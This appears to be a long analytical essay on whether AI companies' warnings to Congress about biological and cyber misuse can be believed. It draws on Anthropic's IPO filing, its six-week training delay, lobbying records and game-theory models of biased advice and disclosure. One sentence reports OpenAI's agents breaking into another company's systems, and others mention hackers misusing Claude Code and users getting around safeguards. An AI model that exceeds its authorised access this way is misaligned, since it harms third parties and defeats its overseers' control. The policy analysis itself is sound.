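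Marketing explains warnings about cyber misuse much better than warnings about biological misuse. A model that finds security flaws is valuable to every company with software to protect, so a warning about it also advertises it. Very few customers want help with dangerous viruses, and many would prefer not to buy from a company whose product might provide it.

The events of 30 November 2026 gave the advertising theory some support. In his essay, Amodei called for a slowdown, but he also mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as this passage attracted attention. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model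 over safety concerns*.

One day's trading can't establish why investors bought. They may have liked the software passage, expected regulation to help Anthropic, or reacted to some other news. At least, a warning paired with a voluntary delay did not stop them from buying.

Anthropic's prospectus fits less well with the theory that talk of danger impresses buyers, since one would then expect the company to emphasize danger when selling its own shares. thezvi found that the company instead mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering, and tried to sound as much like a normal business as it could.

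### The charge of distraction

Other critics think that warnings about catastrophe benefit companies by drawing attention away from present harms. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues with whom they had written an earlier paper on language models published a reply. They argued that talk of hypothetical future risks ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few firms. A company might have to pay for these harms today, while a possible pandemic in three years costs it nothing now and lets it present itself as part of the solution.

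The best evidence against the charge that warnings about catastrophe distract from AI's immediate harms comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

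A two-hour Senate subcommittee hearing can cover only so much, and in July 2023 Amodei spoke mostly about misuse. The experiments therefore answer the charge of distracting from present harms as it applies to the public, but only partly as it applies to legislators. The charge would be stronger if Anthropic had avoided the subject of present harm altogether, but the company has committed $200 million to work with governments on the economic disruption AI may cause, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

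### Government contracts and government retaliation

If a company persuades officials that its models matter to national security, those officials may want to buy them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Private briefings on weapons and hacking also introduce a company's staff to the people who award such contracts. A developer seeking these contracts has an incentive to make alarming claims about foreign adversaries and misuse, and to avoid annoying the government.

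Anthropic angered the Pentagon, its customer, by refusing to let it use the company's models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

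The quarrel was about what the military could do with Claude, so it doesn't clearly show what a company loses by warning Congress. But Anthropic has also warned investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company listed investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts among the possible consequences, and said it expected to keep speaking out.

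Anthropic's prospectus also listed possible government action against employees' visas. The company did not have to show that the government had threatened anyone, because a prospectus lists what might happen. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, Anthropic had 219 approvals for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*.

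Officials have other ways to punish a company. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that the administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company earlier in 2026 with little justification. It adds that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the administration would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". This threat makes anything developers now tell the government harder to interpret, since a company might warn officials out of concern or agree with them out of fear of punishment.

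### Protection from later blame

If someone uses a model in an attack, its maker would like to point to a transcript in which it warned Congress. The warning shifts some responsibility to legislators who did nothing. A company with this motive would probably prefer broad warnings that name many dangers and give few numbers, and would resist laws that would make it pay for the damage.

It is hard to know how well a public warning would protect a company in court. It may help show that the company acted openly. But if a developer tells senators that its model might help someone make a weapon, the statement also proves that the developer foresaw the danger, which an injured person suing for negligence often has to establish.

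Anthropic has reason to fear such a lawsuit. It warned in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the entire insurance industry, could cover. Amodei's support for ordinary civil liability is therefore some evidence against the theory that he warns legislators mainly to avoid blame. If that were his aim, he would have asked Congress for the kind of liability shield that other dangerous industries have sought.

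### Pressure from staff

Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about AI and can resign and talk to reporters. According to thezvi's account of the prospectus, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and $35 billion in annual revenue, or over $6.6 million per employee. It can therefore afford to give up a lot to keep these researchers.

Amodei openly writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the mechanism but points out that applicants know which answers will make them look like a good fit, so they may overstate how much the practice mattered to them.

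If staff pressure explains the warnings, then warnings and safety measures should follow what employees want, and companies with less worried employees should say less. Outsiders have trouble telling staff pressure from sincere concern among executives, because executives who care about safety hire people who care about it. Employees have financial as well as moral interests, since many own shares and could lose money if a law seriously slowed the company.

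### What the companies did after they spoke

In May 2023 Sam Altman recommended to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. The next month Billy Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) that OpenAI had pressed European officials not to classify its general-purpose models as high-risk.

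In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. The company argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

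These positions are partly consistent, since OpenAI has generally preferred federal rules to state ones and can support a national licence while opposing a state bill. But a licensing agency of the kind Altman proposed in 2023 could stop a company from releasing a model, which is close to what he called disastrous two years later. In between, the political climate had changed, and so had the chance that Congress would act on his proposal. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules.

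Anthropic first asked legislators to remove a proposed new state agency from SB 1047 and to limit penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. A company that wanted the heaviest possible rules for its rivals would not have asked for weaker ones. But a critic following Wei and colleagues could fairly say that getting a bill weakened is also regulatory capture.

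In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its capability thresholds, and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier promise had been valuable because keeping it might hurt the company. Dropping it is probably the strongest piece of evidence that competition can override Anthropic's stated concerns.

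Nine months later Anthropic did slow down. Amodei announced in an essay that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei attributed the delay to the need for better security and alignment and said no incident had prompted it. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

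The company also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving over 100 more, Mynavi News reports. It would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making the next one more capable. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker.

The cost of the six-week delay to Anthropic is hard to estimate. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. If rivals keep to their schedules, a delay of that length could use up nearly a quarter of the period in which a new model earns most of its money. But small-scale research continued during the delay, and outsiders can't check when pretraining would otherwise have begun. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion,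 so it could afford to wait.

The delay contradicted a prediction that thezvi had made in October, based on the prospectus, that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later Anthropic slowed down alone, at least briefly. It has made no binding promise to do so again, and the version of its policy that contained such a promise is no longer in force.

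### Money on both sides

The industry is also paying to elect legislators, with money going to opposing sides. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group opposed to rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" American AI development. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns part of OpenAI, gave it a combined $50 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the group was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races while OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules.

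OpenAI said the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI didn't mean being against regulation, and a spokesman for Leading the Future said it wanted a strong national framework. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks. Reuters also cites a New York Times report that the Brockmans backed out of giving another $25 million.

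The charge of hypocrisy is persuasive but incomplete. Leading the Future supports a federal law of some kind, and at least one of its candidates wants that law to block state regulation. So "we support national rules" can mean that the federal government should restrain AI companies, or that it should stop states such as California from doing so. A legislator who hears the phrase from a witness should ask whether the company would accept a federal law that left stricter state laws in place. Amodei has said he would want such a law.

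Anthropic also spends money on politics. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Wilcox adds that Anthropic hired former Biden administration officials, including Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, for its policy work. It had spent less on direct lobbying, with federal disclosures showing $720,000 in 2024, compared with $1.76 million for OpenAI and more than $24 million for Meta.

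This spending counts against the idea that the industry is united in promoting a scare. The largest contributions went to candidates who oppose restrictions, which is the kind of influence that experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared most. Anthropic could still be pursuing its own interest, because companies can support rules out of self-interest as well as oppose them.

### What the share listing changed

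On 19 November 2026 Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq after the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record, so the value of Amodei's stake now changes daily. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that he held about 240.6 million shares before the offering, including some options and unvested stock, and was selling about 3.4 million, or 1.4% of them. His remaining shares were worth about $25 billion at the closing price on 30 November. They gained roughly $3.5 billion on the day he published his essay.

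Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The prospectus describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Even a founder who keeps the pledge will have billions left, and will have more to give away if the shares rise. Google and Amazon, two of the company's largest investors, made no such pledge.

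An ordinary listed company answers to shareholders who can replace its managers if they sacrifice too much profit. Anthropic limited this pressure in advance. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

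Amodei can therefore delay a model without much fear that angry shareholders will remove him. But the structure doesn't force him to delay one. The duty to "balance" leaves directors wide discretion, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue to enforce it, not the people a model endangers.

The listing also creates some legal risk for public statements that the laws on lying to Congress do not cover. Buyers can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Later statements, including a chief executive's essays, can lead to liability for securities fraud if they mislead investors, though the investors must show intent or recklessness. Companies get extra protection for forecasts that carry suitable warnings. Securities law protects people who trade shares, so a misleading remark about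 biology that never affects the share price would probably not lead to liability.

Legislators can now compare what Anthropic tells them with what it tells investors in its prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when that company went public. The length is weak evidence that the company is alarmed. Jay Ritter, who studies initial public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Lawyers have good reason to include everything, since investors sue over what a company left out.

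The content of the prospectus is more useful. Anthropic states there that people can misuse AI "to conduct cyberattacks or to design biological weapons", which matches its warnings to Congress. It says that bad actors have already used AI to help carry out high-profile cyberattacks, and repeats its claim about the Chinese hackers, while it says that biological misuse "could result in even greater harm". In 2023 Amodei warned senators that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. Press accounts of the prospectus, published after that period had ended, mention no new date.

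Anthropic was also franker with investors than with senators about its defences. In 2023 Amodei told senators that the company had put mitigations in its models. In its prospectus, the company warns that users may get around its safeguards, that these may become outdated, and that it may disable them by accident, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company adds that its identity checks vary with how customers access the model. A senator worried about biological weapons could ask which customers Anthropic doesn't check.

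## When a warning from an interested party should be believed

People tend to believe statements that hurt the person making them. American courts usually exclude hearsay, but for the same reason a judge may admit an absent person's statement if it was so damaging to that person's money or liberty that a reasonable person would have made it only if it was true. A company's warning that its own product could help someone start a pandemic seems to fit this pattern, but how much it should persuade a legislator depends on what the company expects to happen after giving it.

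Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then hears a warning about it from a firm that stands to lose by giving one. Suppose also that such a firm warns about 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the 200 dangerous ones would lead to 120 warnings and the 800 safe ones to 40. Since 120 of the 160 warnings would be true, she should now put the chance of danger at 75%.

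Now suppose the firm gains by warning, and warns in 90% of dangerous cases and 50% of safe ones. The same 1,000 models lead to 180 true warnings and 400 false ones, so a warning raises the estimated chance of danger only to about 31%. This firm is more likely than the reluctant one to warn when the danger is real, but its warning is much weaker evidence because it also warns so often when there is none. Its silence is stronger evidence of safety, lowering the estimated chance of danger to about 5%, compared with about 10% when the reluctant firm says nothing.

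A legislator who can't tell which kind of firm is warning her, and thinks the two equally likely, should move her estimate to about 41%. She should also become more suspicious of the firm. Firms that gain by warning give most of the warnings, so the chance that she is listening to one rises from 50% to 78%.

These percentages are invented, and the real ones would be very hard to estimate. Someone would need a list of cases in which developers knew their models were safe, including those in which they kept quiet.

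### Is a developer's warning against its interest?

A warning can hurt a company by bringing lawsuits and hostile officials, or help it by advertising its model or burdening rivals. Legislators can judge each statement separately, since one company makes many kinds. Anthropic's report that hackers had used Claude Code was more clearly against its interest than a forecast about what AI models in general might do in three years, because such a forecast spreads the blame across the industry.

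The relevant interest is the one the speaker perceives at the time. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei called for a slowdown, but if he had expected them to fall, he was still speaking against his perceived interest.

A speaker with nothing to gain can also be wrong. A firm full of people who are very anxious about AI might warn about half of all safe models without any profit motive. In the example above, its warnings would be exactly as weak as those of a firm that warned for money. Speaking against one's interest is evidence of sincerity, but a legislator also needs to know whether the speaker can reliably tell dangerous models from safe ones.

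### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from such a statement when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

Suppose the risk from an AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows the number, but the legislator doesn't. She chooses how strictly to regulate, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants strictness to match the risk. Her loss is the square of the gap between the two. The company wants strictness to exceed the risk by an amount b, and its loss is the square of the gap between the strictness she chooses and the level it wants. If b is 0.1 and the risk is 0.5, she would choose 0.5 if she knew the risk, and the company would like her to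 choose 0.6.

The company can't credibly report the exact number. If the legislator believed every report, a company that saw 0.5 would say 0.6. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would say 0.7. Vague messages can still be credible, because the smallest exaggeration available is then a large one, and the company may not want to exaggerate that much.

Suppose there are two messages, "low" for risks below some cutoff t and "high" for risks above it. The legislator responds to each with the average risk it covers, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". A company that sees a risk exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between these responses, so its favourite level of strictness, t + b, must lie halfway between them:

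t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

When b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The legislator acts at 0.15 if the company reports a low risk and at 0.65 if it reports a high one. A company that sees a risk of 0.3 wants action at 0.4, which is 0.25 from each, so it has no reason to prefer either report. If it sees a risk of 0.2, it wants action at 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits that the risk is low.

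A third message can't survive at this level of bias. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives a condition under which each range of risks must be wider than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4. Three ranges would need more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 units of room, and there is only 1. When b reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and even two messages are too many. The legislator then acts at 0.5, as she would have done if nobody had spoken. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that workable divisions of this kind exist, and supplied a correct one. The result itself stands.)

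Reassurance from a company that leans towards alarm is more informative than its alarms. At b = 0.1, "low" narrows the risk to a range 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. At b = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.1, so the company sounds the alarm for 90% of possible risk levels. An alarm then raises the legislator's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.55, but reassurance lowers it to 0.05. Smith's *Cheap Talk* notes the same pattern in corporate reporting, where managers who want a high share price can be more precise about poor performance than about good performance.

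If Anthropic leaned towards alarm in 2023, its most credible statement about biology was probably the one it published the day after the hearing, that the effects were "likely small today". Amodei's admission that models filled in the missing steps "incompletely and unreliably" deserves similar weight. The senators seem to have paid more attention to the forecast.

This conclusion assumes that the company already knows the risk, but developers choose what to investigate. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) let the speaker choose what to learn, at a cost, and found that a speaker who wants more action can then be more precise when urging it. A company that pays experts to spend 150 hours on biological weapons may be able to describe danger more precisely than safety.

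### Why the model only partly fits

Companies have some reason to tell Congress the truth, because false testimony can lead to prosecution and a company may want legislators to believe it again next year. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies speakers who can lie but face a penalty for it, a case between talk that carries no penalty and evidence that nobody can fake. Such penalties probably make statements about test results more credible, but help much less with forecasts.

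The model also assumes that the legislator knows the company's bias, b, but real legislators disagree about it. Some think Anthropic wants slightly stricter rules than they do, and others think it wants rules that would remove its competitors, whatever the risk. If the second group is right, the company would always push for the same thing, and legislators could learn nothing from its messages about how large the risk is. Smith proves this in a few lines: if two messages led to different actions, every company would send the one that led to the stricter action.

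A legislator can also make communication fail by refusing to listen. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to make any of them informative, even if the two want exactly the same thing. A senator who has decided that all warnings are attempts at regulatory capture may therefore get less informative warnings.

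A speaker with a fixed goal can still make credible comparisons. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and cares only about making a sale, and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller can't credibly praise either good, but can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a company that only wanted legislators to worry might honestly tell them whether biology or hacking was the greater danger.

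This reason to believe a warning holds only if the company doesn't care which danger legislators worry about, but warnings about hacking advertise its models better than warnings about other dangers. Wolitzky raises the same doubt in general about equilibria in which the speaker is indifferent between messages, because even a small private preference may then decide what the speaker says.

### Several audiences and several companies

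Speaking to two audiences at once can make a company more honest. Smith describes Frank Gigler's model of a firm that must raise money while facing a competitor. The firm wants investors to think demand for its product is high and its competitor to think demand is low. If it talks privately to either, it can convey nothing about demand, because it wants that listener to believe the same thing whatever demand actually is. If both hear the same public statement, the firm's incentives to overstate and understate demand partly cancel, so the statement can be informative.

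If a developer wants legislators alarmed and investors calm, as many people would expect, its public testimony deserves more trust than a private briefing on the same subject, because investors can hear the testimony too. A prospectus that repeats the testimony then deserves some trust as well. This reasoning fails if investors also like the warning, and the rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November is some reason to think they don't always dislike it.

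Legislators can also compare what different companies tell them. In the simplest models of two equally well-informed advisers, both advisers tell the truth because the listener would respond to any disagreement with an action they both hate. Wolitzky considers this result fragile, since it fails if advisers occasionally make honest mistakes and their biases are large. Truthful reporting is more robust when there are several issues and the advisers' biases point in different directions, because the listener can rely on each adviser on matters where it has no reason to mislead.

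Agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, is weaker evidence than agreement between Anthropic and a company that depends on open-weight models. It is weaker still if Anthropic and OpenAI learned about the danger from the same contractor. The theory also assumes that each adviser knows the truth independently of the other, but developers mostly know about their own models.

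### Evidence that a legislator can check

Companies sometimes offer test results as well as their opinion. If a listener can verify whatever evidence a speaker shows her, the speaker can hide evidence but can't invent it. Sanford Grossman and, separately, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that hiding it may not help the speaker.

Suppose companies want to look safe, and each has a verified danger score from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely. A company with a score of 1 will publish it, so a legislator will guess that a silent company has a score of 6, the average of 2 to 10. Companies with scores from 2 to 5 would look more dangerous than they are if they stayed silent, so they publish too. The legislator's guess for the rest rises to 8, and companies with scores of 6 and 7 publish. This continues until the legislator assumes that any silent company has a score of 10.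 Economists call this unravelling.

Milgrom's main example is a salesman, but he also mentions regulated firms. He describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism", meaning she assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. His proof requires that she be able to detect withholding, so that she can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the evidence, which is closer to a Senate hearing. The salesman presents the results that best support his case, so the buyer should assume that the others were no better than the weakest one she heard. Similarly, a company that wants to cause alarm will present its most frightening results. If it has time to describe three tests, a legislator should assume that the rest were no more frightening than the mildest of the three.

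A legislator also needs to know how many tests there were, because three frightening results out of three are very different from three out of 200. In 2023, no senator asked Amodei for the total. Milgrom suggested studying cases where the buyer can't verify how much information the seller has, but left that for later work.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would affect their firms' prices but not their future earnings. His answer was that investors may not know whether a manager has any information, so silence might mean bad news or no news.

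The effect can be large. Suppose again that the risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that there is a 50% chance that a company which wants to look safe never ran the test. If it did run the test, it will publish any risk below about 0.59 and hide anything higher. The legislator can't tell hiding from ignorance, so she will treat silence as a risk of about 0.59. That figure rises to about 0.76 if she is 90% sure that the company ran the test, and reaches 1 only if she is certain.

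Outsiders often don't know which tests an AI company has run, and a company can avoid an unwelcome result by not running the test. In 2023 Anthropic had not yet run its planned comparison with a search engine, so nobody could infer anything from the missing result. If an audit established which tests a company had run, its silence about the results would be much more informative.

Some evidence is also too hazardous to publish. In Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith's *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (2023), managers reveal only sufficiently favourable news, and when disclosure is costly, silence can mean that the news wasn't worth the cost. Publishing evidence about biological weapons can help an attacker, and the evidence that would best support a company's warning would help the most. A company that has found a route to a pandemic virus and a company that is bluffing may therefore both issue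 a grave warning and decline to show the proof.

The risk of misuse can justify withholding recipes, but it is a weaker reason to withhold success rates. When a company withholds both, a legislator can reasonably apply some of Milgrom's scepticism and suspect that the missing numbers would weaken the company's warning.

Unravelling also requires the listener to know what the speaker wants her to believe. Legislators who think Anthropic wants to look safe will take a missing test result as a sign of danger, while those who think it wants to cause alarm will take it as a sign of safety. The company may not know what legislators want either, and *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes how uncertainty about an audience's preferences can keep a speaker quiet. For example, a frightening test result might lead one official to offer a developer a contract and another to impose an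 export control.

### Biased advisers

Calvert argued in 1985 that a legislator should sometimes prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one, because a biased adviser can surprise her. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied this argument to foreign policy, where leaders' mistakes have serious consequences. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert leaders to a bad plan in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

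Suppose the legislator who puts the chance of danger at 20% will restrict a model only if the chance exceeds 60%. A warning from a neutral adviser who is right 80% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe, raises her estimate only to 50%, so his advice never changes her decision. An adviser who loves new technology might warn her in only 40% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones. He misses most of the dangers, but a warning from him raises her estimate to 91%, so she restricts the model.

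Calvert concluded that a rational decision maker will sometimes seek advice from people who share her leanings. They may be the only people who could change her mind. A senator who wants to leave AI unregulated should listen carefully if a company built on open-weight models warns that one of them is too dangerous to release. A senator who already favours strict rules would learn more from Anthropic if it said that a model gives little help with biology.

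The argument holds only if the listener knows which way the adviser leans and the adviser does not exploit her trust in surprising advice. A developer that knows legislators trust reluctant warnings has a reason to make every warning sound reluctant. Legislators may also disagree about which way an adviser leans. A warning from Amodei would surprise a senator who thinks of him as the head of an AI company, but one who thinks of him as a man who has worried about AI since 2016 would expect it.

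Consulting more people isn't always better, either. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult a loyal adviser who knows less, a biased expert who knows more, or both. If the expert becomes more biased, the leader may do best to drop the loyal adviser, because this keeps the expert truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the expert instead. A committee faces a similar choice between developers who know their models and government scientists who have less access to them. It can't follow the paper's advice exactly, though, because it can't stop its members from reading what other experts have written.

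### Costly signals

A speaker can also support a claim by doing something that would be harder if the claim were false. In Michael Spence's classic 1973 example, employers can't observe ability, but able workers find education easier, so they can get enough education that less able workers wouldn't bother to copy them. Employers can then infer ability from a degree even if the courses taught nothing useful.

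An expensive act is evidence that a warning is sincere only if the act costs more, relative to its benefits, for someone who is pretending. Suppose it is worth $2 billion to a developer to have legislators believe that its next model is dangerous, and that the developer can show concern by delaying the model. The delay costs a worried developer $1 billion, after allowing for the disaster it might avoid, and costs a developer that knows its model is safe $3 billion in lost sales. Only the worried developer will delay, so the delay is informative. If it cost the other developer $1.5 billion, both would delay and legislators would learn nothing from it.

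Anthropic's six-week delay in November is some evidence that its worry was sincere, because the company gave something up, and one that was only pretending to worry would probably have been less willing to do so. But Anthropic would have given up little if it was short of chips or behind schedule, which outsiders can't see. Any benefit from looking responsible just after a share listing also makes the delay less convincing.

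Even a perfect signal of this kind would reveal only what the company believes. Workers in Spence's model know their own ability, but a developer can be sincere about a biological risk that it has misjudged. It could delay every model for a year without making its assessment of the biology more accurate.

Costly acts can also signal that a product is safe. Sobel mentions warranties, which cost less to offer on a product that rarely breaks. If a developer accepts full liability for attacks carried out with its model, legislators have some reason to think it expects few attacks. Amodei's support for civil liability may therefore be better evidence of confidence in Anthropic's safeguards than of fear about its models. That evidence is weaker if the company couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

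Signals of this kind are also wasteful. Sobel notes that in the standard model, everyone who sends a costly signal ends up worse off than if the listener had known the truth. Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information just by talking, rather than through such signals. Legislators will probably have to base most of their judgements on talk as well.

### Experiments on how audiences respond

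Ordinary people find speakers more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966), participants read statements by a criminal or a prosecutor about how much power the courts should have. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but when he argued for stronger ones he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

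Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, found something similar with a political candidate's speech about a company that was polluting a river. Participants who had reason to expect a pro-business speech found a pro-environment one more persuasive and the speaker less biased. This effect helps a developer whose audience expects a sales pitch and hears a warning. The same testimony may therefore persuade a legislator who knows little about Anthropic more than it persuades one who has followed the company for years.

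People tend to discount too little when a speaker has something to gain. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When the researchers had them disclose this, the advisers exaggerated more, and the participants didn't subtract enough to make up for it. Asking a witness about his investors, as Hawley did in 2023, may therefore protect legislators less than they hope.

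*Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) also tested the economic models directly, by having participants play versions of Crawford and Sobel's game. Speakers revealed more of the truth, and listeners trusted them more, than the theory predicts. Real warnings may therefore carry more information than the calculations above suggest, but legislators may also be too ready to believe them.

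Suspicion can make a warning backfire. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) presents a model of voters who think that the people sending them information may be biased. In this model, negative information about a candidate can make a rational voter like the candidate more. By the same reasoning, a senator who believes that closed-model companies are trying to destroy open-weight AI might think better of open models after hearing another warning about them.

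Interested parties seem to mislead people most easily by staying silent. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had one participant decide whether to show a number to a second, who had to guess it. The first participant benefited when the second guessed high. Those with low numbers often hid them, and the second participants guessed too high, even though they knew there was a number to show.

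## How company-funded risk studies are made and where the sponsor can influence them

Whoever pays for a study usually has a say in what the researchers ask and how they investigate it, so an AI company can shape the evidence about its models before it decides what to disclose. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the points at which reviewers of drug research think a sponsor can influence a study: the framing of the question, the design, the conduct of the study, the analysis, the choice of results to report, and the "spin" in the conclusions. An AI developer can also choose which version of its model the researchers get, and it can withhold results on the grounds that they would help an attacker.

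A company-funded risk study is a study of a model's dangers that a developer or a developers' association pays for, whoever carries it out. An association of AI developers helped pay for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which is a useful example because its researchers published so much about how they ran it. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. About half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

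### Choosing the threat, the experts and the model

Someone first has to decide which attacks to study. After the red-teaming that Amodei described to the Senate, Anthropic hired Gryphon again to work out which kinds of biological misuse its models should refuse to help with. Casagrande wrote that Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, and that the resulting list included collapsing an ecosystem and reconstructing the redacted parts of sensitive documents. A sponsor that wanted alarming results could instead study only tasks its model already does well, while one that wanted reassuring results could pick a hard task that no chatbot can make easier, such as stealing a sample from a guarded laboratory.

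The sponsor then chooses the experts. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose honest views already suit it and does not interfere with their work. They write that drug companies did this in heart medicine by funding scientists whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became prominent in the field because of the money.

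A developer can influence a report's conclusions by choosing which experts to hire. Biosecurity specialists, who have spent their careers thinking about attacks, can make the report more alarming, while people who think, as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does, that hands-on laboratory skill is the main obstacle to such attacks can make it more reassuring. Both groups have relevant knowledge, so a good study would probably employ both.

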